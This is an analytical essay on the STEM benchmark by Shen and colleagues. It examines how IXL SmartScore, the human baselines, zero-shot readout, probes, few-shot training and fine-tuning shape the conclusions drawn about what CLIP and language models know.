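Shen and colleagues write that models fall 54.7% short of average elementary students. This figure compares the models' average SmartScore in grades 1 to 6, 40.8, with a reference score of 90: (90 − 40.8) / 90 = 54.7%. The 90 is a high threshold on IXL's scale, not an average of children's scores.

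IXL's *Set SmartScore goals for your suggested skills* labels 80 as proficiency, 90 as excellence and 100 as mastery. It recommends 80 as a goal for many students and calls the two higher scores "tougher goals to reach". The models' shortfall would be 49% if measured against 80, though 80 isn't an average either.

SmartScore depends on the difficulty of the questions, how recent the answers are and how consistent the student is, as well as on whether the answers are correct, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. According to IXL's guide for teachers and parents, correct answers raise the score a lot and mistakes lower it only a little until it reaches about 70. The questions then get harder. Above 90, a correct answer adds only 1 or 2 points and a mistake takes off 3 to 8, so a student may need ten correct answers in a row to get from 90 to 100. According to another version of IXL's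 guide, reaching 100 takes at least 28 questions in all on most skills.

The exact formula is proprietary, but with a typical gain of 1.5 points and a typical loss of 5.5, a student above 90 has to get roughly 79% of the hard questions right to keep the same score. Scoring is much more forgiving lower down, where even random guesses can add up. In the STEM experiment, random guessing reached an average SmartScore of 51.1 in mathematics, just below zero-shot CLIP's 52.9. On a pre-kindergarten skill, counting on ten frames up to 3, guessing scored 84, which IXL would call proficient.

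Children also reach their scores differently. *How the Dynamic Nature of IXL's SmartScore Supports Student Learning* (Schonberg, 2023), an IXL research report, shows that some students reached 80 after getting only 50% to 80% of their answers right. They could learn as they went because they received feedback and a written explanation after each answer. A student who keeps practising can always reach 100. A child's final SmartScore therefore partly measures persistence, while a model whose weights stay fixed gets no better at the skill during the session. In describing their simulated sessions, Shen and colleagues don't say when a session ended, which matters because the score goes up and down with every answer.

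SmartScore also changes the gaps between CLIP's settings. In science, few-shot training raised accuracy by 24.9 points but SmartScore by only 5.2, from 33.9 to 39.1. In engineering, the fine-tuned model had higher accuracy than the few-shot model (67.7% against 61.9%) but a lower SmartScore (37.4 against 43.9). Part of the disagreement between the two measures may come from the choice of skills, since the team calculated SmartScores for only 30 skills in science and 40 in mathematics. But they covered all the engineering skills, so the reversal there must have another cause, such as SmartScore's reward for runs of correct answers or luck in a single session.

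Technology has no SmartScore, so the team used the average accuracy of people on the quiz site Triviaplaza, 68.6%. Zero-shot CLIP reached 68.7%. The Triviaplaza figure is a real human average, but it comes from people who choose to take computer quizzes, and nothing suggests they were elementary students.

The team also gave 80 questions, 20 from each subject, to seven university students, whom the appendix describes as PhD students. For CLIP's score on each question, the team used CLIP's accuracy on the whole skill instead of its answer to that question.

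| Subject | Seven students | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90.7 | 53.8 | 91.9 |
| Technology | 62.9 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| Engineering | 86.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 92.1 | 44.3 | 83.5 |
| Average | 83.0 | 56.1 | 74.6 |

These are the only scores for people and models on a shared set of questions. They suggest that fine-tuned CLIP was about as accurate as the students in science and technology but well behind them in engineering. The 8.6-point gap in mathematics is less certain. With only 20 questions, the margin of error on the seven students' score could be as wide as 12 points if they tended to miss the same ones.

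The small sample also distorts the comparison between CLIP's settings. In engineering, fine-tuning appears to lower CLIP's score from 65.5% to 60.3%, but on the full test it raised the score from 55.1% to 67.7%. The 20 sampled questions covered a mix of skills on which fine-tuning happened to lower the score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for details that would help here: the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the team recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. Shen and colleagues give the number of students and their level of education, and explain how they calculated the models' scores. They don't say how they recruited the students, how much time the students had or whether the students could look things up. PhD students are also a much harder comparison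 than elementary pupils, so a model could score below these seven and still above most of the children IXL wrote the questions for.

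## Zero-shot scores: what a model can show without training

After correction for guessing, zero-shot CLIP scored only 7.4% in mathematics. The score depends on what information the encoders' vectors contain, how much of it the readout can extract, and how the question presents the task. A weakness in any of these lowers the score, so the score alone doesn't show that CLIP learned almost no school mathematics in pretraining. For a few skills, researchers have tested CLIP's vectors separately from its readout and found that they contain much more information than its answers show.

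### What one similarity score can do

Take the question of which of two pictured pairs of magnets attracts more strongly. Suppose the magnets differ only in how far apart they are, and the options are "Pair 1" and "Pair 2". A child compares the two distances. CLIP's image encoder produces its vector v without access to the question, and the text encoder produces t₁ and t₂, one for each option, without access to the picture. If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is the dot product, and CLIP picks Pair 1 when

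v · t₁ > v · t₂, or equivalently v · (t₁ − t₂) > 0.

The difference t₁ − t₂ is the same for every picture, and no later step compares the distances. For CLIP to get such questions right, the image encoder itself must determine which distance is smaller and record the result along the direction that separates "Pair 1" from "Pair 2" in the text encoder. Web captions provide little training signal for this, since hardly anyone captions a picture by saying which magnets pull harder. On the grade 3 version of this skill, Shen and colleagues recorded a SmartScore of 18 for zero-shot CLIP and 63 after fine-tuning.

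On counting questions, too, CLIP can choose "four" over "three" only if the image vector is closer to the vector for the sentence with "four". Rotation questions are even harder, because the answer often depends on how two drawings relate, and each comparison uses only one image vector.

### Swapped colours, shuffled words and wrong counts

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP can tell which colour belongs to which object (attribute binding). For example, given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose correctly 58% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple shapes, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, a set of computer-generated animals.

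CLIP did slightly better on ARO, a test that uses real photographs, scoring 63% on both attributes and relations between objects. ARO also tests word order by offering shuffled versions of a caption alongside the original. With captions from the photo collection COCO, CLIP picked the original only 48% of the time.

Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) collected 540 pictures of two to ten objects for *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* and gave CLIP nine captions for each, identical except for the number. A small version of CLIP picked the right caption 31.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The team suggests two reasons why the score wasn't higher. First, captions seldom give exact numbers for larger groups, since people write "a group of" instead. In a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, the team found over 158,000 usable examples for "two" but only about 100 for "ten".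 Second, CLIP's training rarely rewards counting, because the nouns in a caption are usually enough to match it with its picture.

Paiss and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on about 200,000 pictures, pairing each correct caption with a copy that gave the wrong number. Accuracy rose to 75.9%. It reached only 44.3% when they used the same pictures without the wrong-number captions, so the training task mattered as well as the data. The experiment doesn't show whether CLIP learned to count or to use number information it already had, because the training could change the whole model.

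### Information lost in the comparison

Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's vectors to test whether the vectors record which colour belongs to which object. One probe predicted the cube's colour from the image vector alone, and another predicted it from the caption vector alone. The team also tried to correct the readout by replacing the usual score v · t with v · (At), where A is a single matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. They left both encoders unchanged.

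| Scenes | CLIP, swapped captions | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | CLIP with the matrix, swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

In PUG:SPAR, attributes are correlated with positions, so a probe could use an animal's position to guess its colour. The team made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut, and the results barely changed.

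The probes on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE chose among eight attributes, so random guessing would score 12.5%. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a probe could reach that score using a vector that recorded the two colours in the scene but not which object had which. The probes scored far above both baselines.

The matrix is more direct evidence than the probes because, with it, CLIP itself chooses the right caption. The matrix has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP, and can only recombine information already in the text vector. This is the clearest case of a pretrained model having information that doesn't show up in its zero-shot answers.

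The near-perfect results come from simple, artificial scenes, and the case is much weaker for photographs. On ARO, a matrix trained on COCO captions raised the score on relations from 63% to 82%, but on attributes only from 63% to 69%. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights against altered captions raised the attribute score to just 71%.

In a follow-up, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked at why the comparison fails when each vector separately holds the information. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. If each object's vector were simply the sum of a colour and a shape, the pairing would disappear:

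(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere).

The probes detect something extra in CLIP's object vectors for each combination, but it doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. The team trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. For objects left out of the training, the predicted vectors usually had the right colours and shapes, but the image vectors had the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP's image and text encoders may each have a largely memorised code for "red cube", with little in their training to make the codes agree.

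Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is built into cosine similarity. They prove that, under their assumptions, no model of CLIP's type can represent the basic content of pictures correctly and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. However, Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes, and these models bound attributes almost perfectly, even for objects absent from training. With 125,000 possible objects, the models went from below chance to near-perfect when the share of objects in training rose from 30% to 40%.

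The disagreement is largely about what counts as correct. The proof requires the vector for a picture of two objects to match those objects as closely as possible and all others as little as possible, but a multiple-choice question only requires the right text to score higher than the wrong ones. So for school questions, CLIP's training is a more likely cause of the failure than cosine similarity.

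### What linear probes add

Zero-shot CLIP works like a linear probe, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains. In the score v · t, the text encoder supplies the weights that a trained probe would learn from labelled examples. Comparing CLIP's zero-shot accuracy with a trained probe's therefore helps to separate the image encoder's contribution from the readout's.

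Prompt wording mostly affects how an answer is read out of the model. In *DEFTS* (2026), better wording steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but made much less difference to a classifier that assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average vector.

Probes have also found information about rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested the version of CLIP that Shen and colleagues trained. A probe received the vectors for a written character and a rotated copy, and predicted the angle of rotation, from 10 to 90 degrees in steps of 10. It was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. For quarter turns, it was right 99.1% of the time. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) also rejects the idea that CLIP-style encoders discard orientation. But the first paper's probe received both vectors together, which zero-shot CLIP's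 readout doesn't allow.

The evidence for counting is less convincing. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on counting between 1 and 100 objects in computer-generated pictures, with twelve possible answers. A small CLIP scored 20.4%, against 8.3% for guessing, while the best of the newer models reached 84.0%. Probes found number information early in the image encoders of both strong and weak models, and the paper attributes most of the difference between models to later, language-related stages. However, the probes were trained on pictures of equal-sized dots, in which more dots also means more coloured area, so they could have measured area instead of number.

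### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than information already in the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. To test a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word a random label and trained the same probe on those labels. The language model can't have learned random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes did much better on this check than larger, nonlinear ones.

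Some later studies use random labels differently. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested probes for object rotation on three vision-language models. On a coarse version of the task, the probes scored 28 to 39 on a scale adjusted for guessing, and slightly below zero with random labels. The result with random labels makes an error in the procedure less likely, but it's a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's. None of the test objects appeared in the probes' training data, so memorising labels could not have helped the probes predict the random ones in the test. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the same words appear again in the test, so memorising their labels helps.

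Another check is to run the same probe on a network that lacks the skill. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on their image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. Uselis and colleagues probed encoders with random weights and identified objects 71% of the time from image vectors and 60% from text vectors, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. Probes can evidently score well without any learned binding, so CLIP's lead over these networks measures what its pretraining contributed better than its much larger lead over blind guessing.

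Uselis and colleagues also checked which part of CLIP's vectors the probes needed. When they subtracted the vectors of the objects in a picture, accuracy in identifying those objects fell from 96% to 1%. When they subtracted the vectors of other objects instead, accuracy was 92%. This suggests that the probes depended on a specific part of the representation, but it doesn't show that zero-shot CLIP uses that part when it answers.

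### Captions in place of pictures

The language models in the STEM experiment had a different handicap. Shen and colleagues gave them captions from a model that combined a vision transformer with GPT-2, an older language model. If the caption for the magnet question were "two pairs of magnets on a white background", it would fit the picture whichever pair was closer together, so knowing physics would not help the language model choose. When the answer options are pictures, two different diagrams may get the same caption.

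GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-chance score in technology is therefore poor evidence about its knowledge of computers. The examples it got right were mostly about the names of things, such as shapes and animals. Its errors more often involved symmetry, the direction of forces or finding patterns. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the skills, but captions also tend to keep the names of things and leave out their geometry. Retesting the model with careful human descriptions of the same pictures would help separate the two explanations.

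### The same fact in different formats

Text questions avoid these problems with pictures, but their format can still hide knowledge. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 105 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B, saved at different stages of its training, on 230 simple facts, such as national capitals. They asked for each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement was true.

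Each format had ten wordings. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, the team also put the correct answer in each of the four positions. Averaging over these versions keeps a model's preference for a certain letter or phrase from being mistaken for knowledge.

If the model kept a single record of each fact, it should be able to retrieve a fact in every format it had learned to handle once it could retrieve it in one. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this, the model could not retrieve the fact in the second format. For a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

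These percentages probably overstate how separately the model stores its facts. The team counted a format as learned once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. At that stage, a model may fail on many facts because it is still learning the format. But the effect persisted with more training. In the final 7-billion-weight model, interactions between particular facts and formats explained 23% of the variation in the results.

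The team found further evidence in the weights of other models. In one of these, OLMo-2-7B, they switched off small sets of components chosen for one fact in one format. Accuracy on that fact in that format fell by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

If the model could state a fact in its own words, it could generally produce it in other formats too, but this was less likely if it could only pick the fact from a list of options. On school tests, a correct open answer is therefore stronger evidence that a model can answer the multiple-choice version than a correct multiple-choice answer is that it can answer the open one.

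### What low and high scores justify

A low zero-shot score shows only that the model fails with that input, readout and format. To conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, an experimenter would also need to rule out an uninformative caption, try other formats and, where possible, probe the model's internal vectors. Even if a linear probe fails, the model may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

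A high score shows that the model can answer those questions without further training, but the model may be using a shortcut. In one set of pictures, Fu and colleagues kept the total area of the objects constant, so each object got smaller as the number rose. The average score of the three weakest models, including CLIP, rose from 20.2% to 32.2%, possibly because object size now gave a clue to the number. When Paiss and colleagues searched for "nine hearts", CLIP returned a picture that contained eleven hearts and a printed 9. On a worksheet that prints the numeral beside the right number of hearts, a model could get full marks for counting just by matching the numeral. A high score is better evidence of counting if the model still does well when the experimenter removes the numeral and varies the size of the hearts.

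## Few-shot scores: examples in the prompt and examples in the weights

Few-shot training raised CLIP's average on the STEM test from 54.4% to 67.8%. Shen and colleagues infer that CLIP "has already stored STEM-related knowledge" and that a few samples can trigger it. They don't explain the inference, but presumably they reason that 16 questions are too few to teach a skill, so a model that does much better after training on 16 must have had most of the skill already.

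That may be true of many skills in the dataset. But 16 questions per skill is a lot of training compared with a prompt, and can be enough to teach a simple rule.

### What 16 questions per skill can teach

| Subject | Training questions | Most weight updates | Validation questions | Few-shot gain (points) | Share of fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1,312 | 820 | 37,343 | 24.9 | 68% |
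| Technology | 144 | 90 | 1,713 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Engineering | 96 | 60 | 3,440 | 6.8 | 54% |
| Mathematics | 5,616 | 3,510 | 171,776 | 19.6 | 56% |

With a batch size of 16, the weights change once per skill on each pass through the data, so ten passes give 820 updates in science and 3,510 in mathematics, or fewer if early stopping ended a run. Fine-tuning may have involved fewer updates, because a batch size of 128 allows only 782 if its maximum of 100,000 samples counts repeats.

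In science and mathematics, few-shot training used only about 1% of the available training questions but produced 68% and 56%, respectively, of the gain from fine-tuning. This makes the stored-knowledge explanation attractive. The 69% in technology means little because both gains there are close to their margins of error.

The alternative is that CLIP had good general features and learned the school knowledge from the 16 questions. Suppose its image vectors already record how far apart two magnets are, but nothing in CLIP connects distance with force. All the questions on the skill might follow one template, in which the closer pair pulls harder. A wrong rule that picks the right answer half the time has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting all 16 questions. Even if there were 1,000 such rules, the 16 questions would eliminate all of them about 98% of the time. Training doesn't test rules one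 by one, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 16 examples can be enough to teach a rule when the features are already there.

A useful control would be to train CLIP on the same questions with the answers reversed, so that the weaker pair of magnets is always labeled correct. If CLIP learned the false physics as quickly as the true physics, its speed would not be evidence that it had already learned the true physics in pretraining. Shen and colleagues don't report such a test.

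Fine-tuning on about a hundred examples can teach a language model a procedure that it can't pick up from a prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 27B strings of 20 zeros and ones and had it work out the parity, writing "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 solved strings in the prompt, it got about 2% of new strings right at best. After fine-tuning on about 100 strings, it got 100% right. Each string contains 20 answers, so the model trained on about 2,000 answers. It may already have had the procedure in some form that the prompts didn't elicit, but the simpler explanation is that fine-tuning taught it.

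The technology results fit either account of CLIP. If few-shot training mostly taught rules, it would add little here, because a model can't work out the name of a seventeenth logo from knowing 16 others. It would also add little if CLIP's zero-shot score already reflected the names it knew.

With one question per skill, the whole technology training set fits in a single batch, so at most ten updates pushed CLIP's accuracy below its zero-shot score.

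### Choosing the best version

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that earlier studies of few-shot ability had used many held-out examples to choose prompts and training settings, which someone with only a few examples couldn't do. They called the stricter setting, with no held-out examples, "true few-shot learning".

They tried two methods of choosing with only the few examples available. Cross-validation trains on some of the examples and tests on the rest, in rotation. Minimum description length favours the settings that let a model encode the examples in the fewest bits. On average, both methods were only slightly better than choosing at random and much worse than choosing with held-out data. Both often picked models that did significantly worse than a random choice.

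This objection applies to the STEM experiment, since its validation sets were 12 to 36 times as large as its few-shot training sets. The drop in the technology score after one- and two-question training also suggests that the team didn't count the released CLIP as a candidate. If they had, its validation score would probably have been high enough for them to keep it.

Selection is unlikely to explain most of the 24.9-point gain in science, though. Bornschein and colleagues tested a selection method that uses each example first as a test question and then as training data. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on 30 examples from each of 23 tasks, this method gave an average accuracy of 52.8%. Ordinary training gave 53.2%, using one group of settings for all the tasks, chosen with a large amount of held-out data. The difference is well within the margin of error. Choosing settings separately for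 each task might have helped more, but probably not enough to explain most of the science gain. In technology, selection could account for the whole 2.2-point gain.

### What examples in a prompt supply

Solved examples in a prompt can show a model the answer format, the possible answers and the task. They can also supply a rule that is new to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the common view that examples activate the relevant knowledge in a model's weights.

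The clearest evidence for that view comes from tasks whose answers the prompt doesn't contain. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on six tasks, including naming a country's capital and giving a word's opposite. The zero-shot prompt was just "Input:", a word or number, and "Output:". The model usually copied the input and averaged 0.3% accuracy. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3%.

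On capitals alone, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 97.0%. None of the test countries appeared in the 16 example pairs, so the model must have learned their capitals in pretraining and used the examples to identify the task.

Researchers had found that examples shift the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question is, and they called this shift a task vector. Skianis and Likas later wrote a constant version of it into the model's weights and removed the examples from the prompt. The model then got 89.5% of capitals and 85.5% of opposites right. A constant shift can't supply a different capital for each country, so it must work mainly by signalling the task.

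The same method reached 48.4% on English-to-French translation but less than 1% on doubling a number or adding seven, although prompting had scored over 80% on both arithmetic tasks. Examples may do something more complicated in arithmetic. Or the method may have been too crude, since the team tuned only where in the network to add the shift and how strong to make it.

Examples also help with the answer format. Skianis and Likas cite a 2022 study by Sewon Min and colleagues, who attributed much of the benefit of examples to showing the format and the set of possible answers.

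But models can also learn something new from a prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* describes tests on artificial languages, in which strings of symbols follow a grammar invented for the experiment. After seeing up to 32 valid strings, a model had to give new valid strings higher probabilities than copies of them with one error. The AUC score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Models in the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, and those in the Llama-3 family averaged 0.59.

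No model could have learned these grammars in pretraining, but pretraining still affected the results. Prompting worked worst when the team kept a grammar but replaced its symbols with tokens that are rare in pretraining data.

A gain from prompting is good evidence of stored knowledge only if the examples don't contain what the model needs for the test questions.

### Five examples on Turkish school questions

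School exams often meet that condition, because a handful of solved questions can't cover a whole course. *TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,032 text questions from an online platform run by the Turkish Ministry of Education, covering nine high-school subjects from physics to Turkish literature. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%.

The team tested 12 open models on 900 of the questions, with no examples and then with five from the same subject. Each of the five had a different letter as its answer, so the examples didn't favour any letter. These are half of the results:

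| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 23.1 | 43.6 | +20.5 |
| Trendyol-LLM 7B | 33.3 | 34.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3 8B-IT | 38.3 | 46.4 | +8.1 |
| Command-r | 42.4 | 54.9 | +12.5 |
| mT0-xxl | 44.8 | 33.9 | −10.9 |
| Llama-3 70B-IT | 64.6 | 67.3 | +2.7 |

After correction for guessing, Gemma 7B's score rose from about 4% to 30% when the prompt included five example biology questions. Five questions can't have taught it much biology, so it must already have learned far more of the curriculum than its zero-shot score indicated. The examples probably helped it to answer with a letter.

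mT0-xxl did much worse with examples, and the drop is more than twice the margin of error. Its developers had fine-tuned it on many tasks in many languages, and Yüksel and colleagues attribute the drop to its focus on zero-shot use. Five solved questions may have made the input less like what it had trained on. It can't have forgotten any Turkish history, because its weights didn't change. Without examples, mT0-xxl beat Gemma 7B by 21.7 points. With five, it trailed by 9.7. The order of the two models depends on the setting, so neither score alone is a fair measure of what they know.

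Examples can also lead a model to write an answer that the scoring program can't read. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 25.0% with five short examples because it started writing out solutions to all five before it got to the test question, and often ran out of space. With five examples that included the reasoning, it scored 70.1%.

Worked reasoning in the examples raised GPT-4o's mathematics score from 59% to 84%, but lowered Llama-3 8B's from 30% to 7%. Examples that ask a model to reason in Turkish don't help much if it can't reason well in Turkish. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites recent findings that extra examples don't consistently help either, especially in smaller models, and may make the useful ones harder to find in a longer prompt.

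### The same examples in both places

Researchers took some time to compare prompting and fine-tuning fairly. *Catwalk* (2023), by Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, includes a typical unmatched comparison. On 17 datasets, the best fine-tuned models improved on guessing by 62% more than the zero-shot models did. But the two groups contained different models, and the largest zero-shot model was about ten times the size of the largest fine-tuned one.

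Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, objected to comparisons between models of different sizes. They controlled for size, using models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and found that prompting and fine-tuning generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data. Results for both varied a lot with model size and the number of examples.

Later work shows how the number of examples matters. Bornschein and colleagues compared the methods on Big-Bench Hard, a group of 23 tasks that language models found difficult in 2022. They also tried fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained solved examples, then giving it examples again in the test. The average accuracies were:

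| Examples available | Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning with 30 examples but did not improve with more. Fine-tuning kept improving and was 8 to 13 points ahead with about 150 examples. A comparison at a single number of examples can therefore favour either method.

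On the six word and number tasks, Skianis and Likas found that the 16 pairs gave similar average accuracy whether they were in the prompt (89.3%) or used to fine-tune all the model's weights (86.5%). Fine-tuning raised accuracy on capitals from 1.9% to 88.6%, again for countries that weren't in the examples. This is the best support for Shen and colleagues' reading of CLIP, because it shows that training on 16 examples can bring out facts that a model already has. The experiment can show this because the training pairs don't contain the test answers. But on the STEM test, questions on the same skill can share a rule, so CLIP could have learned the rule from the training questions.

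Training can also tie a skill to the wording of the examples. When Skianis and Likas changed the prompt to a question-and-answer format, prompting with 16 examples still scored 89%, but a model with a small trained update to one of its weight matrices fell from 88% to 48%. Shen and colleagues tested CLIP in the same format they had trained it on, so their few-shot scores don't measure how well its new abilities would carry over to different wording.

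A model can do much better on new facts when they are in its prompt than when it has been fine-tuned on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* describes an experiment with invented celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned about some of them only from sentences that gave the name before the description. The test then gave it a description and four names to choose from. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the training sentences in its prompt, but close to 0% after fine-tuning on them, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description was.

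The team largely fixed this by having a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the facts and adding them to the training data. The advantage of prompting was also smaller in an invented world of 110 related categories, where other facts could help the fine-tuned model work out a reversal.

On the artificial languages, by contrast, all 18 models in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512 strings, while prompting usually did worse. When the test changed some of the grammar's rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only with the smallest change. So fine-tuning had an advantage when the test closely matched the training, as the STEM test does.

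### A proof that prompting can imitate fine-tuning

If prompting could always reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, it would be tempting to conclude that fine-tuning never adds a skill. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a proof that comes close to this. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For any fine-tuned model and any error ε above zero, Sharma argues that some prompting technique T makes the base model satisfy

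TV(P_base(y | x, T), P_fine(y | x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the question and y is the answer. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of answers.

Sharma assumes that the base model has unlimited computing power, that it can read a prompt of any length, and that the whole fine-tuning dataset is available to put in the prompt. The proof also relies on transformers with unlimited resources being Turing-complete, meaning they can run any computer program. A fine-tuned model is a computable function, so the base model should be able to imitate it.

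The weak point is the move from transformers in general to one particular model. Turing completeness means that, for any program, some choice of weights will let a transformer run it, but a pretrained model's existing weights may not. If the weights that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones were all zero, no example in the prompt could affect the answer to the question that follows, but fine-tuning could still change those weights.

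Sharma's estimates of how many examples the prompt needs have a similar gap. For predicting the next token, the number grows with V/ε² for each context, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and an error of 0.1, that is 5 million examples, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. The total error is ε + η, where η is the error the base model makes in learning from the prompt. Sharma assumes that η is small, but an experimenter would mainly want to know whether it is. In the parity experiment, η was evidently large for Gemma-2 27B, which barely reached 2% with 300 examples.

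Even a perfect imitation wouldn't show that the base model already had the skill, because Sharma's prompt contains the fine-tuning data. The model could learn the task from the prompt, as models partly did with the invented grammars.

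## Fine-tuning gains: existing skill, new skill and shortcuts

On one grade 6 science skill, comparing the concentrations of solutions, fine-tuning raised CLIP's SmartScore from 11 to 100. Suppose each question shows two jars of water with blue particles in them and asks which solution is more concentrated. CLIP could have improved in four ways:

1. It got used to the answer format, in which a text joins a question to an answer and looks unlike the captions in its pretraining.
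2. It learned to use information its vectors already contained, such as how crowded the particles are.
3. It learned something new, such as comparing the number of particles with the volume of water.
4. It learned a shortcut, such as choosing the jar with more blue in it, which works whenever both jars hold the same amount of water.

Each of these would raise the score, and a large gain is probably a mixture. Telling them apart takes a different control for each.

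| Part of the gain | Control | In the STEM experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Fine-tune on questions in the same format about other skills | No |
| Existing skill made usable | Train a probe or a small readout on the frozen model | No |
| New skill | Compare that probe with the fine-tuned model, using new kinds of question about the same skill | No |
| Shortcut | Fine-tune and test again with the picture or the question removed | No |

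Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each subject, so they could have run one version of the first control without more training, by giving the mathematics questions to the science model. Any gain would have come mostly from familiarity with the format, since science questions teach little about the nets of solids. They also tested each model on VQA, where the gains were small, but VQA's questions look so different from IXL's that familiarity with IXL's format may not have helped.

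The four parts won't necessarily add up to the whole gain. A model that can answer a question by a shortcut may not learn the skill, but the same model might learn it if the shortcut stopped working.

### Templates and held-out skills

The STEM dataset has many variants of the same questions, and every skill appears in both the training and test data. Shen and colleagues don't describe how they split the data, but they drew few-shot training questions on every skill from the training set and report accuracy on all 448 skills.

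The engineering questions they print show how alike the variants can be. Four of them begin with the same instruction, to identify the question that someone's experiment can best answer, with only the name changed. In one, Zeke keeps some bananas in bags with holes and others in bags without, then compares the brown spots. The right option is about whether the holes make a difference, and the wrong one is about temperature, which Zeke kept the same. In this example and two others, about painted boxes and tomato seeds, the right option mentions both groups compared in the passage's last sentence.

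A model could learn to look for those two groups and do well on new variants without understanding what an experiment is for. The rule isn't obvious from word similarity alone, because GloVe scored only 48.1% in engineering, about 3 points above guessing. But 12,055 training questions may be enough for a model to learn it. The rule is also close to the skill being tested, since a pupil has to work out what the experiment compares. Testing models on passages that end with a sentence about something the experimenter kept constant would help to show whether they use the rule or the skill.

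A stricter test would hold out whole skills, for example by fine-tuning CLIP on about 360 skills and testing it on the other 88 or so. The released data includes each question's skill and the answers to the validation questions, so this wouldn't require the withheld test answers.

Related skills would have to stay on the same side of the split. The dataset has subtraction with pictures up to 5 and up to 10, nets of solids in grades 4 and 5, and the effects of gene mutations in grades 6 and 7. If the grade 4 nets were in the training data and the grade 5 nets in the test data, the test would again contain variants of questions the model had practised. FLAN's developers dealt with a similar problem by holding out whole families of tasks.

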